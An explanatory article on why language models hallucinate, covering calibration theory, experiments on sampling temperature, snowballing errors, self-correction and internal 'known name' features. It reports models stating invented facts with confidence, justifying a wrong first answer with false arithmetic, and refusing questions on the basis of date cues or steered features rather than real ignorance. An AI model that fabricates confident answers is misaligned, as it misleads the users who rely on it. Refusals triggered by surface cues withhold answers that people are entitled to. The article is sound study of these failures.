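Greedy decoding could make a difference if the model has learned to abstain. Suppose 10% of the birthday questions in the documents are answered with "I don't know". For an unknown person, a calibrated model then gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.10 and each date 0.90/365, or about 0.0025. "I don't know" is about 40 times as probable as any single date, but greedy decoding can still miss it, just as it missed Las Vegas in the earlier example. If every dated answer begins with "He was born on", the first token "He" has a probability of 0.90, against 0.10 for "I". The software picks "He", and the model then has to produce a date.

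Kalai and Vempala deny that writing word by word causes hallucinations, as this example might suggest. Since a document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, training a model to predict each next token is statistically the same as training it to predict whole documents. Kalai and colleagues add that human speakers also produce one word at a time. In their account, errors arise because training fits the model to the distribution of text. Both papers set aside limits on computation, which may lead a real network to begin sentences that it cannot finish truthfully. The *Nature* version attributes the errors more explicitly to "next-word pretraining", but the mathematics has not changed.

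### Experiments with facts that appear once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. The facts were IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model learned from 10,000 records and generated 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records stayed below the singleton rate because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts from that rate, also rose.

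Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated some models. They added one extra count for every pair of neighboring items in a small subset of the training records, which made the models overconfident about those records and left the singleton rate unchanged. Boosting 312 of the 5,000 records halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Boosting all of them had no effect, because the extra counts cancel out when the model converts counts to probabilities.

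For a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned four small neural networks on invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. In one experiment, they trained T5-Small at a singleton rate of about 28%, normally for two-thirds of the run and then with 5% of the biographies repeated ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

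That figure is for biographies the model wrote freely. Miao and Kearns also gave the model prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" and checked its most probable completion. Accuracy on this test ended about where it was before the intervention, whereas with ordinary training it kept rising slowly. They attribute the drop in hallucination to probability shifting from uncertain facts to those the model had learned with confidence. This shift, which resembles lowering the temperature, made free writing more accurate but did not help with questions about a particular person.

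The method is also hard to apply. In GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, repeating biographies late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. Most current assistants use the same decoder-only design as GPT-2, so these smaller gains are probably the better guide to what the method would do for them. Repeating biographies at both stages made little or no difference in any of the four models.

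The link between singletons and errors held in every type of model Miao and Kearns tried, which supports the theory. But the experiments were designed to meet the theory's main assumptions, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper. Miao and Kearns also decided against using the bound as an equation, because the weight of each term varied widely between models and datasets. A singleton rate can therefore show which kinds of facts are riskier, but not what percentage of answers will be wrong.

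### Where real facts differ from the theory

Birthdays are close to random, but many facts are not. An organ builder who finished his first instrument in 1895 was not born in 1890, and a Breton surname makes some birthplaces more likely than others. A model that picks up such clues guesses better than chance. The arbitrary-facts theorem doesn't apply in these cases, and the general formula gives a lower minimum error rate because the model can reject some false statements. But these clues usually leave many candidates for an exact date or year.

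The theorems assume that the training data contains no false statements. A base model may repeat false statements it was trained on, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the theorems' minimum. They also expect higher rates when a fact can be worded in several ways.

The theory does not easily explain invented book and article references. Authors publicize their work, so most publications appear on personal pages, in CVs and in several indexes. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but something else must cause many of these errors. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models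 produce better references on equally obscure topics.

The theory classifies such cases as poor-model errors, which occur when a network represents a pattern badly even though the data contain it. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, probably because such models process tokens rather than letters. R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, correctly counted one.

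The singleton rate for real facts is also unclear. Kalai and Vempala guess that half of trivial posts, such as one about who ate a tuna sandwich where and why, might appear exactly once. They add that more data need not lower the rate, since in many natural collections the share of items that appear once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which can turn repeated facts into singletons. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that simple statistics of the training data could be used to estimate hallucination rates, but only if the model is calibrated well enough.

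### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues hold that it is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers what it can from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI also argues that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain, in its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*.

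In November 2026, Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quoted Vempala as saying that hallucinations "are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". Whether they are inevitable depends mostly on the kind of model. A model that reproduces the distribution of its documents has to guess, but one that departs from it can decline to answer. According to the *Nature* version, an assistant that does not hallucinate should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense.

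Poor calibration alone does not prevent errors, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied models that give some probability to statements absent from their training data, which they call innovation. They kept two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: true statements are rare among possible ones, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, an innovating model almost certainly gives some probability to false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. Whether it spreads its probability over many unseen statements or concentrates it on a few, most of them are probably false. If at most one unseen statement in 1,000 can be true, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 99% of what the model produces beyond its data is false.

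This result also applies at low temperatures, because Das and Srivastava define a language model as any procedure that turns training data into a distribution over statements. Greedy decoding, which concentrates probability on a few statements, avoids the result only if the model stops producing statements that are not in its training data.

Das and Srivastava make a strong assumption about unseen statements. When a model correctly adds two large numbers, it may produce a statement found nowhere in its data, yet there is good reason to favor that statement over others. They accept that feedback on whether outputs are true might reduce hallucination without ending innovation. Their experiments used simple word-sequence models trained on about 2,350 customer reviews, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

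More abstract theory gives mixed answers. In one line of work, an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language, defined as a set of strings, and has to produce new strings that belong to it. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that an algorithm can eventually do this without further mistakes for any language from a countable list. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows mistakes to continue forever and proves that some collections of languages require a higher rate of mistakes than others, while for some no rate is high enough. These results establish what is possible in principle, but they are little help in estimating how often an assistant will get a birthday wrong.

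When an assistant is asked about a fact it never learned, the practical way to avoid an error is to look the fact up or abstain. Little in a base model's training leads it to abstain at the right moments, so post-training would have to teach this. Kalai and colleagues argue that exam-style grading instead rewards guessing.

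## Do the errors go away when the temperature is lowered?

For the famous composer, lowering the temperature eliminates the errors, as described in the guides. At T = 1 the model names a wrong year in 4% of its answers, always due to sampling. With greedy decoding, its accuracy rises to 100%.

For the organ builder, the same change cuts accuracy from 18% to 0%, because the model gives 1871 a higher probability than the true year, 1868. The wrong years come from the model's probability distribution, and greedy decoding only makes the model give the same wrong year every time.

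The effect is less simple between these extremes. The table uses assumed model probabilities of 0.01 for each of 44 other years for the organ builder and 0.001 for each of 40 other years for the composer.

| Temperature | Composer: right year | Organ builder: right year (1868) | Organ builder: leading wrong year (1871) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 44% | 7% | 9% |
| T = 1 | 96% | 18% | 24% |
| T = 0.5 | 100% | 28% | 51% |
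| T = 0.2 | 100% | 18% | 77% |
| T = 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A moderate reduction in temperature helps even in the organ builder example. At T = 0.5, the 44 improbable years lose most of their probability, and 1868 gains some of it. At lower temperatures, 1868 also loses probability to 1871.

The organ builder is also an unlucky case, because the model's first choice is wrong. Suppose the model is equally unsure about the birth years of 100 people and well calibrated, so that its first choice is right for 24 of them, its second for 18 and its third for 14. Greedy decoding, which is temperature 0, then gets 24 birth years right. Sampling at T = 1 gets only about 11, because even when the first choice is right, sampling picks it only 24% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore fixes about 18 errors caused by sampling and loses about 6 answers that sampling got right by luck.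 Accuracy more than doubles, but 76 of the 100 answers are still wrong. No temperature setting can do better on average, because greedy decoding already picks the most likely year for every person.

Sampling errors matter more in long texts about well-documented subjects. If a biography of the composer contains 25 facts, and the model assigns each the same probability as his birth year, independent draws at T = 1 get all of them right only about 36% of the time, while greedy decoding gets all 25 right. The benefit of greedy decoding is smaller when these probabilities are higher. At 0.999 for each fact, sampling at T = 1 gets all 25 right about 98% of the time.

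### Rare facts at two temperatures

Pan and colleagues tested this directly with ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions about details on which web sources disagree. They gave every question to four open-weight models at T = 0 and again at T = 1, keeping the prompt, the reasoning settings and the other sampling settings the same. In the table, "complete" means the answer gave both documented values and nothing wrong, and "failed" means it gave neither value or added a wrong one.

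| Model | Complete, T = 1 | Complete, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 16.0% | 15.8% | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.7% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.8% | 11.3% | 29.5% | 30.4% |

Complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or five questions, between T = 0 and T = 1. None of the four differences was significant (p ≥ 0.53) in a paired test, which compares the number of questions a model fully answered only at T = 0 with the number it fully answered only at T = 1. Many individual answers may still have changed, because gains and losses cancel out in this test.

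Failed recall, which is closer to a count of wrong answers, fell slightly at T = 0 in three models and rose in one. The largest drop, in GPT-OSS-120B, was 1.4 points from 24.4%, so greedy decoding removed at most about one failure in eighteen.

The calibrated model in the example above would have gained much more. Post-training may already have had much the same effect on the tested models as a lower temperature. Reasoning may also matter, because when a model writes several hundred tokens about a question first, those tokens can determine its answer. The recommended settings for the Qwen and Gemma models also include top-p and top-k limits, which remove the least probable tokens even at T = 1. If Pan and colleagues kept those limits in this test, lowering the temperature would have had less effect. GPT-OSS-120B runs without such a limit and had the largest drop in failures, but a difference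 of 1.4 points is too small to prove anything.

Reasoning had a much larger effect than temperature. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B's complete recall was 12.9 points higher with high reasoning effort than with minimal reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain was 14 points. The smallest Qwen3.5 models did slightly worse with reasoning, so it doesn't reliably fix the errors either.

### Questions whose answer is not in the documents

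A much larger experiment varied the temperature in a different setting, where the model answers from documents in its prompt. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. He filled a database with invented facts, used templates to generate documents from it, and asked questions whose answers the database determined. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0).

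Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. The right response was to say that the information was missing, and Roig counted any specific answer as a fabrication. These questions show whether a lower temperature makes a model less likely to invent an answer when it has no information, though they don't test what it remembers from training. A model also has no information to draw on when no training document gave the organ builder's birth year.

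Temperature made little difference to overall accuracy. With documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, a model's accuracy typically differed by around 2 points between its best and worst temperatures, though the difference reached almost 9 points for one small model. The gap between the best and worst models was more than 70 points. At their best settings, GLM 4.5 fabricated answers to 1.2% of the unanswerable questions, the median model to about 25%, and Granite 4.0 H Tiny to 78%.

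Roig also reports the lowest fabrication rate each model reached at any temperature. Choosing the temperature and hardware to minimize fabrication instead of to maximize overall accuracy lowered the rate by less than one percentage point in 28 of the 35 models at that document length. The largest drop was 3.5 points, in Llama 3.1 70B, which still fabricated answers to about half of the unanswerable questions. Yet it correctly answered 90% of the questions whose answer was in a single document. GLM 4.5 Air did about as well on those questions but fabricated answers only 3.4% of the time. Roig infers that developers train resistance to fabrication separately from the ability to find facts.

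In a favorable case, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate from 9.8% to 7.7% with 128,000 tokens of documents, preventing about a fifth of its fabrications. Longer documents had much larger effects on some other models. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to about 70% at 200,000, even at the best temperature for each length.

Roig draws a stronger conclusion, that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. He counted 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and in 48 of them (53%) the lowest fabrication rate came at a temperature above zero. But three of the four temperatures he compared were above zero. If temperature had no effect and all four rates were equally noisy, T = 0 would have had the lowest rate in about a quarter of the combinations, or 22 or 23 of the 90, but it had the lowest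 rate in 42.

That does not establish the opposite conclusion, because the rates are probably not equally noisy. At higher temperatures, a model's eight runs differ, so averaging them reduces the noise. At T = 0 the runs are almost identical, so the average is almost as noisy as a single run. A noisier rate is more likely to be the lowest of the four, and also more likely to be the highest. In the extreme case where the other three settings always tied, T = 0 would have the lowest rate half the time by chance, close to the observed 47%.

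At T = 0, Qwen3 235B fabricated 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip. A 2-point gap between two temperatures is therefore hard to tell from ordinary variation between machines. The evidence for a small advantage at T = 0 is somewhat better for overall accuracy, where that setting was best in 60% of cases.

### Answers that never end

Roig found a clearer drawback to low temperatures, at which more responses ran until they reached the length limit. He treats these responses as endless loops, in which the model repeats itself or keeps generating text without finishing. They were rare with short documents and more common with long ones. Llama 3.1 8B, given 128,000 tokens of documents, hit the limit in 14.1% of responses at T = 0, 10.6% at 0.4, 6.3% at 0.7 and 2.1% at 1.0. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the rate fell from 2.59% at T = 0 to 0.05% at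 T = 1.

The cause is probably the same as for the repeated university name in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model assigns a high probability to repeating it, so greedy decoding selects it again. A random draw occasionally picks a different token, which can break the pattern. Such patterns may have more chances to form in longer documents.

Even a low rate of looping matters for a busy service. GLM 4.7 looped in 0.29% of responses at T = 0 with 128,000 tokens of documents. At that rate, Roig calculates, a company whose 1,000 employees each ask ten questions a day would get about 640 failed responses a month, compared with none at T = 1. Users can recognize an endless answer as a failure, unlike a wrong birth year.

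### Why one experiment found a large effect

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. Accuracy fell steadily as they raised the temperature, in every model and on every set of questions. Some of the smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three collections of quiz questions, without giving the models any documents. For each model and collection, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at T = 0. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2, and limited each answer to five tokens.

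Because of this selection, every question starts with a correct answer at T = 0, so accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the temperature rises. The experiment excludes questions like the one about the organ builder, where the most probable answer is wrong. Fastowski and colleagues chose the questions this way to test how stable a model's correct answers are. Their results measure the errors that sampling introduces on those questions, and cannot show how many of a model's errors a lower temperature would remove.

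A small example shows how the results are consistent. Suppose a quiz has nine questions that the model answers as well as the one about the composer, and two that it answers as badly as the one about the organ builder. At T = 1, the model gets an average of 8.64 right answers in the first group and 0.36 in the second, for a total of 9. At T = 0, it also gets 9, with the first group all right and the second all wrong. An experiment that uses every question, as Pan and colleagues' does, would show no change. An experiment that keeps only the questions answered correctly at T = 0 would exclude the second group and show accuracy falling from 100% to 96% as the temperature rises to 1.

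The results also depend on the range of temperatures tested. Pan and colleagues stopped at 1.0, as did Roig, while Fastowski and colleagues went to 2.0. In the composer example, accuracy falls by 4 points between T = 0 and T = 1 and by 52 points between T = 1 and T = 2, because the higher temperature raises the combined probability of 40 very improbable years to more than half. A collapse in accuracy at T = 2 is good evidence against raising the temperature that far, but little evidence about the effect of lowering it below 1.

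Fastowski and colleagues contrast their findings with *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, which they say found that temperatures between 0 and 1.6 had no significant effect on accuracy. The selection of questions may also explain part of this disagreement.

For each question, the researchers also recorded a "breaking temperature", the first at which fewer than half of the ten answers were right. It tended to be lower when the model's initial uncertainty was higher, as they expected, but the correlation was modest, averaging about −0.5 in most models and −0.24 in GPT-4o-mini. This may be because they measured initial uncertainty over only the ten most probable tokens at each step, while high temperatures also raise the probability of thousands of others.

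Higher temperatures caused the fewest errors in numbers and places and the most in people's names. Fastowski and colleagues suggest this is because names are longer, which gives the model more chances to draw a wrong token. If each correct token has a probability of 0.96, a one-token year comes out right 96% of the time at T = 1, and a four-token name about 85% of the time. A lower temperature should therefore help more with the names of well-known people than with their birth years.

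### Errors that come and go

Another way to look for errors caused by sampling is to ask a model the same question repeatedly at the same temperature. If the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, chance is affecting the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, published the test in November 2026. Its 544 prompts form groups of four similar tasks.

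Eighteen recent models each answered every prompt six times at their providers' default settings. The best models usually succeeded, but were less reliable across repeated attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.8% of single attempts, but its estimated chance of getting all four tasks in a group right on four attempts each (16 answers) was 92.4%. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on this stricter measure came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half came from prompts that it got right one to five times.

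Errors caused by sampling are most likely to be in that second half, but it includes other errors too. At T = 1, a model asked six times about the organ builder would give the right year at least once with a probability of about 70%. The question would then count as one the model sometimes gets right, even though its most probable answer is wrong and greedy decoding would fail every time. So the second half is more likely to overstate than understate the errors that a lower temperature could remove.

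The balance also differs greatly between models. The rows below show how often each model was right in a single attempt, in at least one of four attempts, and in all four.

| Model and reasoning effort | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% |
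| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% |

At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra hardly gains from more attempts. It is wrong about 2.2% of the time, and nearly all of those errors are on prompts that it repeatedly fails. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, is wrong in 31% of single attempts, and about half of those errors are on prompts that it sometimes gets right.

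With low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra also makes intermittent errors. Increasing its average reasoning from 14 to 204 tokens per prompt removed almost all of them but did not change the persistent 2%. A developer can therefore make answers more consistent without changing the temperature. In Claude Fable 5.2, most of the remaining errors were on prompts that it failed repeatedly.

Kelly and colleagues used another model to help classify the wrong answers. In 132 cases, a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and in 42 of these it worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. An unlucky draw during sampling could cause such a mistake, but the experiment cannot confirm that it did.

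The test is limited evidence about rare facts because about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and none of the tasks is meant to require specialist knowledge. The researchers also selected prompts that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use. They never varied the temperature, so the variation could come from sampling during the reasoning, sampling in the answer, or the rounding differences that change answers even at temperature 0.

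### Providers that have withdrawn the setting

Outsiders can no longer run the missing experiment on many leading models because they can't lower the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Claude Sonnet 5, released on June 30, 2026, does the same, and such values can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them.

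AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the same rule for that model as for Fable 5, and some newer Gemini models reportedly ignore the setting.

Ignoring a temperature setting misleads developers more than rejecting it. Many developers reach models through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to several providers. According to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignores the temperature in requests to Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who sets it to 0 there gets an answer sampled at the default temperature and may mistake it for the model's most probable answer.

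The same problem can affect published research. For their main results, Pan and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for every model they reached through a provider's API, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's own API would have rejected that setting for these two models, so they probably ran at the default temperature. The comparison of T = 0 with T = 1 is unaffected because it used only open-weight models, whose users control the sampling.

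Most of the direct evidence on temperature and accuracy comes from open-weight models, with GPT-4o-mini as the exception. When a closed model's temperature is fixed, a researcher can approximate greedy decoding on a short factual question by asking it many times and taking the most frequent answer. If that answer is wrong, the error comes from the model's probability distribution rather than from random sampling.

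## Why does the answer sound sure when the model may be guessing?

A user who asks for a birth year sees the year but not its probability. The model gave 1871 a probability of 0.24 as the organ builder's birth year, and it gave its answer for the famous composer 0.96.

Showing users an average probability for each answer would give them only limited help, because most tokens in a sentence supply wording rather than facts. Suppose an answer about the organ builder has 20 tokens, and every token except the year has a probability of 0.99. The average per token (the geometric mean) is then 0.92, compared with 0.99 for the same sentence about the composer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured this average for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It was about 0.90 for correct answers and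 0.86 for incorrect ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The five most confident wrong answers averaged about 0.95. Kazei used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause these errors.

The probability of the year alone would be more informative to the user, but the software would first have to identify which token contains the fact.

### Hedges are tokens too

A model can express doubt in words, such as "probably", "around 1870" or "I don't know". But the software selects the tokens for these words in the same way as any others. Ordinary generation has no step that checks how widely the probability is spread over different years and adds "probably" if the spread is large. In "He was probably born in 1871", the hedge comes three tokens before the year, so the model has to produce the hedge before it calculates the probabilities for the year.

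A model therefore hedges only when a hedge is a probable continuation, which depends partly on the style of the text. Biographical dictionaries rarely hedge a birth year, since an editor who lacks the date can leave it out, so a model that imitates them will state a year plainly. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. The model had the same information about Batkin in both cases, but post-training had made an apology more likely in a conversation. Post-training does not always make hedging more likely, and Kalai and colleagues argue that training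 and evaluation mostly reward guessing.

A model may also refuse for reasons other than missing knowledge. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 488 questions about events after its training data ended and 296 about earlier events. It refused 147 of the later questions and none of the earlier ones, although it failed on two-thirds of the obscure earlier ones. When asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor (the winner was Rod Steiger). Nearly all the later questions mentioned a year, and Kazei concludes that recent dates, rather than the model's own uncertainty, trigger the refusals.

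The date cannot be the whole explanation, because the model gave wrong answers to another 246 of the later questions. A classifier that used the model's internal state was 7.4 percentage points better at distinguishing upcoming refusals from wrong answers than the best classifier that used only features of the question. So some internal signal seems to influence whether the model refuses.

A model can open cautiously and still answer the question. Kazei forced the model to begin with a typical refusal opening, usually a phrase starting with "As", on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. Only about a third of the responses became refusals, and most of the others still gave an answer.

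### What follows a wrong token

After wrongly giving 1871 as the organ builder's birth year, the model may add that he was 24 when he finished his first instrument in 1895. The age fits the wrong year and makes it look as if someone had checked the date.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4, using greedy decoding. The models answered 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT began 98% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-4 96%, before working through the question. Whenever the answer was wrong, the model went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 stated that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

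The researchers then asked about each false claim separately, in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so the models would not have made many of these errors without the wrong first word. Those percentages may be somewhat too high, because the correct reply was always to reject the claim, and a general tendency to answer "no" would raise them. The models' low accuracy on the original questions, 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, is also hard to interpret, because all questions of a given type had the same correct answer.

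Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 left error rates about as high as with greedy decoding. Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less for prime numbers and 30% or less for flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed false claim.

Errors also cluster in long factual answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked individual claims in such answers from several families of open models. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. The relative increase was 8% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 71% for the 8-billion-parameter version. In the larger model, about 29% of claims were unsupported after a supported claim,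 compared with about 50% after an unsupported one.

Some of this clustering could arise because a model knows less about one part of a topic than another. To test whether the earlier tokens caused later errors, Chakrabarti compared each model's probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two diverged sharply, he made the weaker model less likely to produce the tokens on which their disagreement was most unusual. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the two models constant so that it would not simply import the stronger model's knowledge. But it still used the stronger model's probabilities to choose which tokens to suppress, so a model could not apply it alone.

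The same experiments help explain why the text after an error reads smoothly. The model's probabilities spread over more tokens at the start of an unsupported claim, but this spread fell by half within one token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. In the organ builder's case, the model's probabilities may be spread over many possible years, but once it has written 1871, it can give almost all the probability to a comma or "in" as the next token.

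The larger models in Chakrabarti's paper were more accurate overall, despite its title. On one of his tests, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the one with 32 billion parameters. The larger models made errors less often, but their errors were more likely to lead to further errors.

### Can a model correct itself?

Models trained to reason before answering can write "Wait" and revise an earlier step. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested how far this depends on training, using 14 open models that had not been trained to reason. With the temperature set to 0, he placed the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, the models reached the correct answer 64.5% less often, in relative terms, when the error was in their own answer.

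Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89%. Tsui traces the gap to post-training data. In the ordinary collections he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Self-correction, like hedging, is partly a learned way of continuing a text.

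These errors were planted, and the models could often correct the same ones when a user made them. Tsui also collected mathematical and factual errors that models had made on their own. When he presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Writing "Wait" may prompt a model to redo a sum, but it cannot supply a birth year that the model never learned.

Reasoning models can also have trouble abandoning a wrong line of thought. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted faulty reasoning into the thinking of R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters as they worked on math, science and coding problems, and accuracy dropped sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after incorrect reasoning helped considerably, but the models still did much worse than when they solved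 the problems from scratch.

*PHRBench* (2026) includes newer models and puts the false statement in the prompt. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 points lower with a false statement than with a true one. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. The models relatively rarely pointed out the false statement, corrected it, and reached the right answer. The comparison may overstate the harm, since the true statement could have helped. GPT-5.2's responses averaged only about 45 tokens, so its result is weak evidence about models that reason at length.

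Reasoning can even introduce an error about a fact the model could otherwise recall, when earlier steps lead it away from the right answer. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) calls this a context-sensitive factual hallucination. However, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions in which an intervention improved a model's reasoning but made it less reliable on facts.

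### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

Whether a model tries to answer a question about a person depends partly on the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal signals involved, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to one recognizable kind of input. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories.

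The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the model processed 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly every time, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. Removing the "unknown" feature's influence from the network's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

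Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but they also affected refusals in the assistant version. Post-training therefore seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned. The features also influenced recall, since strengthening the "unknown" feature made the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name give that name less weight.

Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a conversation, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and promotes an apology. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to reply "Basketball" when asked his sport. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they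 suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

This mechanism can fail when the model has learned a name but not the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name activated some "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and these inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model refused to name a paper by Karpathy as well. If the organ builder shares a surname with a better-known colleague, his name might suppress a refusal in the same way.

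The researchers had to use interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to produce a refusal about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka tested 12 open models on real and invented Polish names and found that a model can have the familiarity signal and still rarely refuse. In every model family, a classifier could tell real names from invented ones using the model's internal state before it answered, but only Gemma-4-12B refused without any intervention. Pushing that model's internal state toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing it toward "familiar" lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero.

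Qwen3-14B answered instead of refusing, and its answers were usually wrong. Even for the 10% of names with the most Wikipedia page views, only 16% of its answers were correct. Its internal state differed between real and invented names, but post-training had apparently not connected that difference to refusing.

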